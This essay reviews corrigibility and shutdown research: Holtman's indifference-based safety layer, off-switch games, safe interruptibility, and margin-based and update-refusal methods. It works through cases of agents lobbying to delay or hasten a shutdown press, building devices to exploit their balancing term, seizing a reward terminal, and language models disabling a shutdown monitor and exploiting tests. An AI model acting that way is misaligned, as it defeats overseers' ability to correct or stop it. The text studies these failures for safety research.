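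Holtman's 2019 paper relies on something like this for learning agents. It replaces p with an estimator p_L that improves with experience, and claims that the proofs carry over if each successive version of p_L is consistent enough to satisfy C2. The paper seems to mean C3, the blindness condition, which restricts predictions, since C2 restricts reward functions. The preservation condition would also now require p_L to assign probability zero to a change in the stored reward function. A statistical predictor that leaves a one-in-a-billion chance for anything it has not ruled out fails that requirement.

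### Conditions written into the learned model

Holtman's 2020 paper supplies the zeros it needs by hand. At each step, the compute core of its learning agent receives the signals i and p and a set of sensor readings. From the readings it updates an estimate X of the rest of the world. X is a collection of probability distributions over measurable things, such as the position of a gripper's tip or the number of petrol cars just built. The core also keeps a record of earlier estimates, signals and actions, and fits two predictors to it: P^I for the next signal and P^X for the next estimate. The agent plans with their product:

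P^L(i′p′X′ | ipX, a) = P^I(i′ | ipX, a) · P^X(X′ | X, a) if p′ = i,

P^L(i′p′X′ | ipX, a) = 0 otherwise.

The first line enforces the isolation condition, because P^X takes X and a as inputs but neither i nor p. The second line enforces the signal condition, because p′ always equals i in this model. Training data cannot undo either condition, since they affect only the two predictors and not the formula. The agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead in this model, takes the action with the best predicted outcome, refits the predictors and repeats.

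S2 therefore holds inside the model at every step, and Holtman extends it to the real environment. The core works on direct copies of the incoming signals and outputs the action that is best in the model. Given the same memory and inputs, it outputs the same action regardless of who will control the terminal next.

This holds even if the real environment violates both conditions. If a faulty terminal scrambles the current p, the false value changes only the balancing term, which is the same for every action. All later values of p in the plan come from the model, where they are correct by definition. If the signal affects the surroundings by some route other than the agent's actions, the agent plans as if that route did not exist, because P^X has no input that could represent it. Holtman suggests replacing P^I with a fixed prediction that the signal will stay as it is, and states without proof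 that the agent would behave the same. This follows from S1 and the isolation condition, because an agent that acts as though the current payload were permanent does not need to predict the next one.

The argument is valid because S2 describes a calculation. Holtman contrasts it with the property that a mobile robot never breaks a vase. A learning agent cannot guarantee that property at switch-on, because it concerns the robot's surroundings and the agent does not yet know what its actions do. S2 concerns only the agent's internals, so it holds from the first step, when the record is empty and both predictors may be random functions. At that stage the agent could drive a robot through the terminal and still satisfy S2.

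S1 has the same limit. Under S1, the learning agent acts like an agent permanently devoted to the current payload *and equipped with the same learned model*, so the two share every error. If people upload a function that rewards only electric cars, the learning agent switches to electric cars at once. But if its model wrongly predicts that the presses can safely run at double speed, both agents will run them at double speed. Holtman expects the learning agent to often act differently from one that knows the true physics. Holtman sees no fundamental obstacle to a theorem showing that this difference disappears with time, but does not attempt one. Such a theorem would require unlimited storage and computation, or a sufficiently finite world, along with assumptions about how well the system learns.

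### The polka-dot robot

Prediction errors do more harm in a planner than their average size suggests. If a thousand plans are each worth 10, and the model values 999 of them correctly and one at 50, the agent picks the overvalued plan. Holtman warned in 2019 that a powerful agent with an imperfect model will exploit the noise in the model's weak parts unless it marks down plans whose outcomes it is unsure of. An appendix to the same paper describes worlds where an agent can profit from a device that detects which reward function it has stored. Shielding might make such a device impossible, but an agent with a flawed model of physics could still predict that the device will work and therefore find it worth building.

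The 2020 paper points out a drawback of penalizing uncertain plans, which is that it gives the agent an incentive to make the people around it more predictable. This incentive would apply to anything they do that affects the agent, except their use of the input terminal.

The paper's main example of a prediction failure is a thought experiment about the car factory. The compute core stands in a separate building, and sensors monitor a 5-metre zone around it because the agent could raise its reward by feeding false car counts into the core. Holtman caps the reward for cars at twice the expected output and adds a penalty for entering the zone. Each step of detected intrusion reduces the reward by at least B, the highest total possible under the cap. If output is as expected, tampering gains at most half of B, so an agent that predicts the sensors correctly will stay away.

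The agent considers a plan in which it paints pink polka dots on one of its robots, drives the robot into the building and tampers with the core's inputs. It has no record of how the sensors respond to a polka-dotted robot, so its learning system interpolates badly and predicts only a 0.027% chance per time step that the penalty will trigger. In the story, the robot enters at about step 8 and the factory explodes at step 20. Over those twelve steps the predicted penalty comes to roughly 0.3% of B, ignoring discounting, against a possible gain of 50%, so the agent goes ahead with the plan. At step 15 the tampering corrupts the core's software, which then sends the commands that blow up the factory and kill several people nearby.

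All the theorems hold until the core fails. Every action before then, including the painting, is the one an agent devoted to the current payload would take with the same model, and it would be the same no matter who sat at the terminal. S2 stops holding at step 15 only because the core is damaged, which the proofs do not allow for.

Holtman does not think the sequence is likely. The radar detects the robot as soon as it enters, and an ordinary learning system would then revise the 0.027% upwards, so the sequence requires this revision to come too late. Predicting how a radar alarm responds to a robot also looks easy compared with what a driverless car has to predict. Holtman worries more about a second case, in which the agent changes the factory equipment to speed up production and fails to foresee that the changes will cause an explosion twenty minutes later. In this case nothing touches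 the core and the terminal works until the explosion, but nobody knows of a reason to use it.

### Safety factors and safety cultures

Holtman's reply to such cases comes from civil engineering. A bridge designer simulates the bridge under many plausible conditions, and requires the force on every steel beam to stay below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, say 3. The factor has to cover variation in the steel, which the manufacturer can measure, and extreme weather and future traffic, for which there are past statistics. It also has to cover oscillations, in which wind, traffic and the bridge deck act on one another in ways that analysis and simulation predict poorly. Designers cannot calculate the factor, so they rely on what Holtman calls a safety culture, the written and unwritten rules by which a profession makes decisions that science alone does not settle.

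The corresponding choices for the agent are the 5 metres around the core and the size of the penalty. Engineers could base both on simulations of how well a given learning system predicts the alarm. Holtman declines to recommend values or procedures, arguing that an academic paper should not settle questions that the scientific method cannot.

Much of this is fair. Any proof about a machine leaves a gap between the machine and its description, and in one respect Holtman is better placed than the bridge designer, who has to estimate the weather, because S1 and S2 hold in every environment. But the analogy is weakest in the case of the polka-dot robot. A maximising agent settles on the plans that its model overrates, whereas wind does not search for a bridge's weakest beam. Testing the model's average accuracy therefore reveals little about the plan the agent will choose.

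The factors also work differently. A bridge designer divides a measured strength by the safety factor, whereas a penalty counts only in proportion to the probability the agent assigns to it, and a bad model can put that probability arbitrarily close to zero. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses a penalty of 200 times B. This deters an agent that gives itself a 99% chance of avoiding detection, since the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200 × B, or twice the most it could gain. If the agent assigns the penalty a probability of 0.027%, the expected penalty for the polka-dot plan is only about 5% of B per step, and at a tenth of that probability it would hardly matter. Raising the penalty further creates other dangers. Holtman notes that an agent facing an enormous penalty would put a lot of resources into defending the zone, possibly at the expense of innocent bystanders.

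The more convincing parts of the design do not depend on the agent's predictions. The sensors also set off an alarm for human responders, which works whatever the agent expected. Holtman also suggests a decoy button in its own guarded zone. The agent would get a high reward for pressing it undetected, but pressing it would trigger a shutdown. If the model underestimates how likely polka-dotted robots are to be detected in every location, the robot should go to the button first. The decoy would not catch an error confined to the core building.

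Holtman acknowledges that safety cultures learn partly from disasters. Bridge engineers could learn that way because society survived the collapses. But Holtman also writes that people may not survive discovering a flaw in a powerful agent's goals, and the same would be true of a flaw in its model of the world.

### Planning in a model that is wrong on purpose

The 2021 paper mainly presents a way to describe agents with two diagrams. The *learning world* contains the real environment, S, and the agent's growing record of observations. The learning system uses this record to produce L, a prediction function meant to approximate S. The *planning world* is the imagined future in which the agent works out its best course of action, which it then follows in the learning world. An ordinary agent builds its planning world from L as faithfully as it can, while a *counterfactual planner* deliberately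 alters its planning world. One of Holtman's example agents plans only N steps ahead, although it will run forever. Another plans in a world where its emergency stop button has no effect.

The input terminal shows how much the alteration can matter. Suppose the current payload rewards paperclips. In one step, the agent can either make 10 of them or upload a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 regardless of what happens. Over two steps, with a discount factor of 0.9, making paperclips is worth at most 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, and the upload is worth 0.9 × 10^10000. An agent that plans with the faithful model takes over the terminal, and it would fight the people guarding the terminal even for a 1% chance of success. Holtman's counterfactual version scores every future step with the current payload. The upload then earns nothing in the first step and gives no advantage in the second, so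 the agent makes paperclips.

According to Holtman, this agent behaves exactly like the 2020 agent, though it has no balancing term. The result that took an inductive proof in 2020 can now be read off a diagram, in which no path leads from the future signals to the rewards. The diagram also shows that indifference consists of planning without the agent's forecast of the next upload, however good that forecast is. The designer deliberately makes the agent plan on the false assumption that the press could not happen, which was defect 3 of the 2015 construction. The rest of the planning world comes from L, so the agent still needs a correct model of everything else.

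Holtman uses the distinction to answer the familiar objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent will notice that its safety devices limit its reward and will remove them. Only the agent in the planning world maximises that reward, and the devices do nothing there. Better learning brings L closer to S but leaves the deliberate alteration in place. This removes the direct incentive to disable the devices, but an error in L could still lead to a best planned action that happens to wreck one, and a random exploratory action could do the same. Holtman lists both as remaining failures and says that no technique can provably reduce their risk to zero.

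It is also hard to tell whether L is good enough. Holtman calls a learning system *reasonable* if L eventually comes close to S by a standard suited to the application. A lookup table pairing each recorded state with the next would match the record perfectly without using the agent's actions, but it would be useless for planning, which depends on what would follow from actions the agent has not taken. Holtman expects a preference for simple functions, together with some random exploration, to exclude such tables in most cases.

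The requirement is harder to meet when an agent plans in an altered world. The terminal agent plans in a world where people's uploads have no effect, but if the real terminal has always worked, the record contains no examples of people in that situation. Holtman discusses the same difficulty for a different design, a question-answering system that plans as if its users saw a blank screen. Its learning system has to predict how people respond to a blank screen, which never appears in normal use.

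### Agents that defer because they are uncertain

Indifference removes a reason to resist shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to supply a reason to accept it. In their game a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure of the action's value to her, U. Switching off is worth 0. Suppose the robot thinks that U is 10 with probability 70% and −10 with probability 30%. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4. If it waits, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth 7. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of two quantities,

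E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0),

here 7 and 3. It is positive whenever the robot considers both signs possible. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking, and if it thinks the human might choose wrongly it does better to decide for itself.

The result depends on who knows what, even when all the robot's beliefs are correct. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, and running new code is worth −5 and 5, respectively. If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0,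 for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the assistant's best policy, although it bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when the machine's beliefs are wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour. In Carey's example, only the human knows the value of θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky route is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe route is worth 1. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the machine values the risky route at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the machine takes the risky route whatever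 the human tells it about θ.

In 5% of cases the machine has the error and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the expected value by 2.5. The remaining 95% can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever strategy she adopts. A shutdown button on the risky route does not help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. If the machine is hard-coded to obey, the human can recommend the safe route and order a shutdown whenever the machine takes the risky one. She then gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

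The sign error is a mistake about the goal, and Holtman's terminal is meant to handle such mistakes, since S1 holds for any payload, however badly written. Another of Carey's examples involves a mistake in the model of the world. A machine watches a person choose between a better action and a worse one, but its model treats the two as a single action, and whenever the machine selects that action, it performs the worse one. A proposed safeguard would have the machine follow orders for a trial period and act independently only if it had predicted the person's choices well. This machine passes with a perfect score because its model doesn't distinguish between the two actions. If the better action is shutting down, the machine will forever ignore the order to shut down.

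Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, and that the system should have no incentive to disable this module even if the system's goals, beliefs and list of actions contain serious errors. Holtman's design meets much of this requirement for errors in the goal, but it does not protect against the merged actions. An agent with that fault could accept a payload that rewards shutting down, choose the action its model identifies with shutting down, and keep running, all without violating S1.

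## A planner that computes exactly

Holtman's 2019 proofs assume that agents compute exactly. The agents pick the action that an exhaustive search of all possible futures would find, and both halves of their balancing term are exact totals over imagined futures. This assumption is separate from a correct model of the world, since an agent could know every true probability and still get its sums wrong. A chess program, for example, has a perfect model because the rules fix what every move does to the board, but it has to estimate how good a position is because it cannot follow every line of play to the end.

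The two kinds of error also have different effects. The agent that wrongly predicted 12 petrol cars per step stayed indifferent to the button because the same wrong figure appeared on both sides of its comparison. An error of calculation may appear on only one side, because the agent values its petrol future twice, once when it plans ahead from before the press and once inside the balancing term. If it searches deeply the first time and makes a quick estimate the second time, the two values differ and the agent is no longer indifferent.

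### What an imbalance is worth to the agent

Let ε be the amount by which the agent, looking ahead, expects the balancing term to overcompensate it. If the press comes after n steps, the agent expects

total = W + γⁿ · ε,

where W is the total it would expect if nobody ever pressed the button. With exact calculation ε is zero, so n makes no difference. Otherwise the press itself is worth γⁿε. If ε is positive, the agent will pay up to that amount to bring about a press that would not otherwise happen, and if ε is negative, it will pay up to the same amount to prevent one. Moving the press from step n to step m is worth (γᵐ − γⁿ)ε, provided the error is the same at both times.

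In the car factory, γ is 0.9 and the button press comes after step 6, so an error of 1 in the balancing term changes the value at the start by 0.53. Giving up one petrol car in step 6 lowers that value by 1.18. The agent will therefore give up a car to prevent the press if the balancing term is too low by more than 2.22, which is 2.6% of 86.5.

The same percentage error matters more to a patient agent. If the factory runs forever and the discount factor is 0.9, the balancing term is 100, and a 1% error is worth less than half a car to the agent. With a discount factor of 0.999, the balancing term is 10,000, and the same error is worth about 50 cars.

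In Holtman's simulations with a hand-set reward, the agent didn't lobby when the reward was 2.0 per electric car, but it lobbied to delay the button press at 1.5 and to hasten it at 2.5. Smaller errors should not lead to lobbying, because the agent makes fewer petrol cars when it lobbies. At the lobbying power used there, 0.6, delaying the press by a step takes one lobbying action, and bringing it forward by a step takes two. Given the petrol cars lost and the reward gained, the agent should leave the button alone for any value between about 1.78 and 2.47. At a lobbying power of 5, that range shrinks to between 1.95 and 2.05, so the reward must be set more precisely as the agent gets better at lobbying.

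In another simulation, Holtman reduced the balancing term to 90% of its proper size so that what happened after the press would slightly affect the agent's choices, and it would build a second petrol line that it could stop. The agent built the line, but it also spent two steps lobbying, which delayed the press from after step 6 to after step 8. It lobbied because, under the formula, the missing 10% makes a two-step delay worth 3.2 when two petrol lines are running, which is more than the 2.2 it loses by lobbying. In the original factory with one line, the same delay would be worth only 1.0, and the agent would not lobby unless a single action could delay the press by at least three steps.

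According to an appendix to the 2019 paper, which deals with a different source of imbalance, a small ε does no harm if the agent must give up more than ε to exploit it. That reasoning applies here too, but what the agent gains and what it gives up grow at different rates. A 1% error is worth more when the agent controls a larger share of the economy, while sending a persuasive message to the person at the button may take no more resources than before.

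### Ties

An indifferent agent will often find that several actions are exactly equally good. The theorems compare single actions, so if the corrigible agent and the simpler agent had the same two best actions and chose differently, the stated equality would fail. Holtman therefore has both agents break ties by the same fixed rule, such as taking the shortest command sequence and, among equally short ones, the first alphabetically. The 2020 proofs also assume a fixed way of breaking ties.

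A further clause in the 2019 rule favours actions that leave the reward function unchanged. In one simulation, the agent can build its usual petrol cars while also raising the stored pre-press reward for an electric car from 1 to 1.5. A petrol car still has a reward of 2, so the altered agent would behave as before. Changing the stored reward therefore ties with leaving it alone, and the simulator reports both actions. Holtman added the clause to keep such harmless changes out of the proofs. The clause is demanding because the agent must know which actions have no chance of changing the stored function, whichever function it holds.

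Rounding errors can also break ties. Two totals tie only if they agree to the last digit, so an error of one part in a billion can make the agent prefer one action and never consult the tie-breaking rule. Rounding has already made the button press come one step late in a few simulator traces from the paper's first version. If pressing or disabling the button doesn't lower the agent's total, those actions also tie with ordinary work, and either the rule or a rounding error decides between them.

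### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

The learning agent in Holtman's 2020 paper plans n steps ahead and counts everything later as zero, so it does not need exact totals over endless futures. The proof covers a version in which the balancing term stops at the same point as the plan, although the paper's definition indexes that term differently.

Suppose the agent looks 10 steps ahead and expects people to replace the petrol function after six steps. Over the remaining four steps, petrol cars are worth 68.8 and electric cars 34.4, so the balancing term is 34.4. After the update, the agent expects 34.4 from electric cars plus 34.4 from the balancing term, which equals the 68.8 it expects without an update. Both totals leave out most of the factory's future, but they still balance because they leave out the same part.

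Holtman calls the resulting theorem S1T. An n-step agent with the safety layer takes the same action as an n-step agent that permanently optimizes the current payload. S2, the agent's indifference to who controls the terminal, also holds with the shorter horizon. But the agent ignores anything beyond its horizon, so with a horizon of 10 it will not use resources now to prevent a breakdown 11 steps away, whatever payload people have given it.

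A finite calculation can still be far too long to carry out. With the five actions of the 2019 factory, 10 steps allow nearly ten million sequences, and an agent that can send any combination of commands to its equipment has many more than five actions. Holtman presents the design mainly as an existence proof that the safety layer is compatible with machine learning, and does not address practical shortcuts. A practical planner would examine only some of the sequences. S1T does not cover such a planner, because the planner might search more thoroughly when computing one half of the balancing term than when computing the other.

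A program can avoid much of this difficulty by planning as though the current payload were permanent, which is the behavior S1 describes. The counterfactual planner of 2021 does this, so it never has to subtract one large estimate from another. A poor search will still produce poor plans, and one of them might damage the terminal by accident, but the agent no longer expects to gain or lose from the update itself.

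The 2020 learning agent may also take random actions to gather data. S2 then holds only if the two agents being compared draw the same pseudo-random numbers. This assumption is harmless in a proof, where one of the agents is imaginary, but it is the same kind of assumption as the shared rule for breaking ties.

### Guarantees that arrive in the limit

Instead of planning with a model, many reinforcement learners keep a running estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward follows from taking action a in state s, and correct it with experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how human interruptions affect what these systems learn. In its example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes in a warehouse. When it rains, a person switches the robot off outside and carries it in. The robot may learn from this that going outside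 brings little reward, and stay indoors even in good weather.

Whether it does depends on the learning rule. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the method called Q-learning moves its estimate towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The maximum refers to the best next action, whether or not the robot gets to take it, so an interruption in s′ does not lower the estimate. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions bias its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and a modified Sarsa both converge to the values that would be correct if nobody ever interrupted. The agent therefore again evaluates its actions as if the interruption could not happen, which was defect 3 of the 2015 construction.

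Convergence requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. People therefore cannot be certain to interrupt it in any state, or it would never learn what lies beyond that state. The chance of an interruption may approach 1, but only slowly. For example, suppose the rate of random exploration and the chance of escaping interruption both fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. A random action then gets through with a probability proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the robot still tries every action infinitely often.

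When several agents learn together, interrupting one also changes what the others experience. A car whose driver often brakes by hand, for example, teaches the car behind it to expect sudden stops. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) drops the requirement of convergence, which such groups may never reach. It requires instead that the rate of interruptions not affect how each estimate changes at each step, and that every combination of actions still occur infinitely often. Learners that observe one another's actions can meet these requirements, but independent learners in general cannot unless they receive a signal when an interruption occurs and discard what they observed during it.

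Exploration also has to fade more slowly in a group. If two robots both follow the 1/√n schedule, the chance that both get a random action through falls as 1/n². The sum of these chances over all n is finite, so some combinations of actions may never occur again. Using fourth roots instead of square roots would make the sum infinite again.

Holtman's S2 holds from the first step but does not guarantee that the agent will ever act well. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems guarantee optimal behaviour eventually, but give no bound on the bias after any finite number of steps. Holtman compares the effect of such a bias to lobbying, because it could shift the chance of future interventions in a particular direction.

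### Margins for error

An equation fails with the slightest error, while an inequality can have room to spare. Nayebi builds on inequalities. The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

- U₁ is +1 for waiting for the human's answer and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
- U₂ is a penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works.
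- U₃ is +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ is a penalty for changing what the assistant could still achieve afterwards, by a range of other measures.
- U₅ is the ordinary task reward, which lies between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ fall steeply enough that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible. Each of these failures costs the assistant at least some margin Δ in total utility. If a policy falls short of the best possible total by no more than ε on average, it cannot commit a failure with margin Δ more often than ε/Δ of the time. Adding up three such margins gives

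P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (planning error + 4 × learning error).

With weights of 50, 30, 20, 10 and 1, a task reward between −1 and 1, and irreversible actions that score −0.5 or worse on U₄, the margins are 48, 28 and 3. If the planning and learning errors are both 0.01, the chance of failure in one round is at most about 2%.

That tolerates far more error than an exact equation does, but the learning error here is the error in the weighted sum. If each of the five utilities is off by 0.001, the sum can be off by 0.111, and the bound rises to 17% even with a perfect planner. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, because the errors would grow with the margins. The theorem also assumes a limit on the largest error over all possible histories, although the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error. A system that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about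 an unusual case, such as a robot covered in polka dots.

The bound for many rounds is much weaker. Nayebi requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total the assistant can score in one round. Δ₃ is at most α₄, and the largest total is more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an assistant hardly plans ahead, since a reward two steps away counts for less than an eightieth of its size. The bound also multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. At γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, that factor is about 1.1 billion. A lie in the tenth round lowers the assistant's discounted total from the first round so little that a very nearly optimal policy can include one.

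A companion result guarantees that, over many rounds, people do at least as well as if they had shut the assistant down at the start. The paper calls this guarantee informative if the expected task reward in each round is at least B. But B is also the maximum task reward, so the reward would have to equal B in every round, and the formula then permits no error.

Nayebi's approach also makes assumptions that Holtman's does not. Designers must be able to measure deference, truthfulness and impact well enough to train on them, and every sub-agent must inherit the same five utilities. The promised benefit to people requires that the overseer always switch the assistant off when its action has a lower expected value than shutdown, and that shutdown not be harmful on average.

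### An agent that could refuse updates for free

Hudson avoids the balancing term by giving the agent the seemingly dangerous ability to freely refuse any update. Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses updates sent during the action and one that accepts them. Both versions earn the value the action would have under the original goal *if the agent refused*, and the accepting version also earns a small bonus δ. The discount factor is zero, so the agent considers only this immediate reward, which already includes the long-term value.

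In the grid example, a robot that could refuse the shutdown without penalty has no reason to take the detour past the disabling button. The transformed rewards are 8.1 for the direct path with refusal, 8.1 + δ for the direct path with acceptance, and at most 6.56 + δ for the detour. The robot therefore takes the direct path and accepts the shutdown.

Accepting beats refusing by δ however wrong the estimate of 8.1 is, because both versions of the action use the same estimate. But if the robot overrates the detour by more than 1.54 relative to the direct path, it will take the detour past the button and disable the signal. Hudson notes that the method does not discourage blocking an update signal when doing so loses no value, so designers must ensure that interference lowers the value the robot expects. As in the car factory, the value lost by interfering determines how large an error people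 can tolerate.

Hudson objects that methods like Holtman's work only when the state space leaves out the agent itself or the shutdown signals, which is a separate problem from calculation error. Hudson makes the same objection to *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The objection is only partly right about Holtman, whose states include the button or terminal and, in 2019, also the agent's reward function. But most of the compute core is outside those states, so it still applies to an agent that can reason about its own hardware.

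The transformation requires that the agent either have the option to refuse or be able to predict what refusing would lead to. The original goal must also be what Hudson calls basic, meaning that it places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent holds. The proof that the agent performs as well as before also assumes that the world reacts to the agent's actions and not to its stored goal, an assumption much like Holtman's blindness condition. However, the definition of corrigibility compares whole sets of optimal actions, so it needs no shared rule for breaking ties.

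The paper has no error bound like Nayebi's, but it tests systems that only approximate the theory. In a grid world where one shutdown channel is authorised and another is not, agents trained on the transformed reward usually disabled only the unauthorised one, while agents trained by other methods almost never did this. A later experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, under a monitor that would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do so. The models disabled the monitor in 73% of cases when told that they could, and in 1% when told to pursue the transformed version of the same goal. With the transformed goal, they still tried to exploit the tests about 92% of the time. The models were given this goal as an instruction and not trained on it, so the experiment measures how well they follow a description of a corrigible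 goal more than what an optimiser of that goal would do.

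## No other channels between the agent's goal and the world

An agent that predicts and calculates perfectly can still lose its indifference to the button through a *side channel*, which is any route, other than the agent's official actions and the official button signal, by which the stored goal affects the world or people affect the agent. For example, the goal affects the world through a side channel if an engineer reads the reward function in the agent's memory and cuts the factory's power because of it. A crowd that breaks in and smashes the assembly line affects the agent through another. The blindness condition of 2019 and the isolation condition of 2020 exclude side channels from the goal to the world. The preservation condition rules out people tampering with the stored goal, but in Holtman's models they can still affect the agent in other ways.

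### The blindness and isolation conditions

In the 2019 design, the reward function is data inside the world, where something might read it. The blindness condition requires that p(rx, a, ry) not depend on which of the three functions r is. For example, if two factories are identical except that one agent has R in memory and the other has R_S, and both agents send the same commands, then every later event must be equally likely in both factories. Holtman concedes that physics poses some obstacles to perfect blindness, but expects engineers to get so close that the difference has no practical effect.

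In the 2020 design, the isolation condition requires that P^X, the probabilities for the rest of the world, not depend on the current payload i or the previous payload p once the agent's action is given. Holtman concludes that it should be impossible to build a sensor that reads i and p directly from the core.

This requirement is awkward because people overseeing a powerful machine have good reason to check which goal it is running. Strictly, even a display that shows the payload violates the condition, since the display is part of the world. But the display affects the agent's behaviour only if someone reacts to it in a way that matters to the payload.

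Suppose the car factory has such a display, wired to the core, and the workers dislike electric cars. Whenever the display shows the electric payload, they work at half speed. S1 still holds, because it needs only the signal condition. Before the update, the agent therefore acts like one that will pursue petrol cars forever. That agent would go on building petrol cars after the upload, but at half speed, for a reward of 10 per step instead of 20. Postponing the upload from the end of step 6 to the end of step 7 gains it 10 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.3. At a lobbying power of 1, this takes one lobbying action, which reduces its reward by about 1.2, so the agent lobbies. If the signal in the core never changed, it would have no reason to lobby. Its behaviour therefore depends on what controls the signal, so S2 fails.

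Holtman's learning agent would ignore the display because the isolation condition is written into its learned model, but the agent with a perfect model would take the display into account.

A leak does more damage in the 2019 design, and the agent can create one itself. The design's theorems compare agents with different functions in memory, so all three equalities can fail if events in the world depend on which function is in memory.

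### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman discovered this problem while writing the proof. Holtman could not complete it without the blindness condition, and so asked whether an agent could benefit from deliberately breaking that condition. An agent can do this by building a detector that reads the stored reward function and connecting it to a mechanism that slows or stops electric car production if the detector finds R_S.

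The real agent never sets off this device, because it has the full function R in memory both before and after the button press, and R_S is only one part of R. But the balancing term f_c subtracts V(R_S, R_S x), the value of an imagined future where the agent has only R_S in memory and so sets off the device.

Suppose the device halves electric car production. At the button press, with 19 steps left, the agent's calculation changes as follows:

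| | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined petrol future, V(R_N, R_N x) | 173.0 | 173.0 |
| Imagined electric future, V(R_S, R_S x) | 86.5 | 43.2 |
| Balancing term (petrol minus electric) | 86.5 | 129.7 |
| Electric cars the agent will really build | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Total expected at the press | 173.0 | 216.2 |

The agent gains 43.2 without losing any cars. This resembles the fault in the 2015 construction, where the minus sign made the bonus larger when the shutdown goal was damaged. That bonus only made up for a real loss, but here the loss is imaginary, so the agent keeps the whole bonus.

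The agent can collect the bonus only when people press the button, so it now has an incentive to get them to press it early. Discounted to the start, the bonus is worth 23.0 if the press comes after step 6, and 25.9 if it comes after step 5. Building the device in step 3 takes up a whole step of petrol production, worth 16.2, so the agent gains by building it in either case. At a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent can bring the press forward by one step if it lobbies in steps 4 and 5. It then makes two fewer petrol cars, which loses about 2.8, but the earlier press adds a little over 2.9 to the bonus.

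Holtman's simulated agent behaves the same way at this lobbying power. It builds petrol cars for two steps, builds the device in the third, and lobbies for an earlier press in the fourth and fifth. At the higher lobbying powers shown, it starts lobbying before it builds the device.

The agent in these simulations already has the optional penalty for losing equipment that R_S will need. The penalty is 10,000 for any step in which an agent with R_S in memory could expect less than 5. It would deter the agent from using a device that stopped electric production entirely, but a device that halves production leaves far more than 5 when the button is pressed.

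### Shielding the core or changing the imagined future

Holtman's first remedy is to make the detector impossible to build. After the button press, an agent with R in memory and one with R_S take exactly the same actions, so a detector cannot distinguish them by their actions. It has to measure the hardware that stores the function, or the calculations that use it. Holtman would therefore shield the compute core and surround the shielding with generators of electromagnetic, acoustic and gravitational noise. Penalty terms would keep the agent out of a safety zone around the installation. The two values that should cancel would then differ by less than the utility the agent would lose by building a detector, so it would not build one.

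Shielding does not stop an agent whose flawed model of physics predicts that a detector would work, because the sabotage happens only in the agent's predictions. Holtman also says the remedy holds only if nobody discovers new physics, which is a significant qualification for a design meant for arbitrarily advanced agents.

Holtman finds shielding unsatisfying because it puts up physical barriers against something that happens only in an imagined future. The second remedy changes that future instead. The new balancing term is

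f_cT(rx) = V^TN(R′_N, rx) − V^TS(R_S, rx).

The two halves of f_c describe agents with R′_N or R_S in memory. In f_cT, both halves start from the state rx, with the agent's actual function r still in memory. The superscripts TN and TS stand for rules that translate this function before the agent acts on it. An agent that finds R in its memory acts on R′_N under TN and on R_S under TS. Under both rules, an agent that finds any other function acts on it unchanged.

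A detector that looks for R_S now finds R in both imagined futures, as it does in reality, so it never sets off the sabotage. The balancing term stays at 173.0 − 86.5 = 86.5. A device that halves electric production whenever it finds R would reduce the subtracted future to 43.2, but it would reduce the real future by the same amount. The total would be 43.2 + (173.0 − 43.2) = 173.0, the same as without a device.

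The proof for f_cT does not need the blindness condition, only a new version of the preservation condition. The new version covers three agents that all have R in memory but act on R, R′_N and R_S respectively. It requires that none of them ever choose an action that alters the stored function.

This is an improvement because it turns an assumption about physics into a choice of formula. However, it covers only detectors that read the stored function. In Holtman's model, the next state depends on the stored function, the rest of the world and the action, but not on the calculations running in the compute core. A real core might draw power differently when it acts on R_S than when it acts on R′_N, and a device could conceivably react to that difference. The theorem does not cover such a device, because the core's calculations are outside the modelled world.

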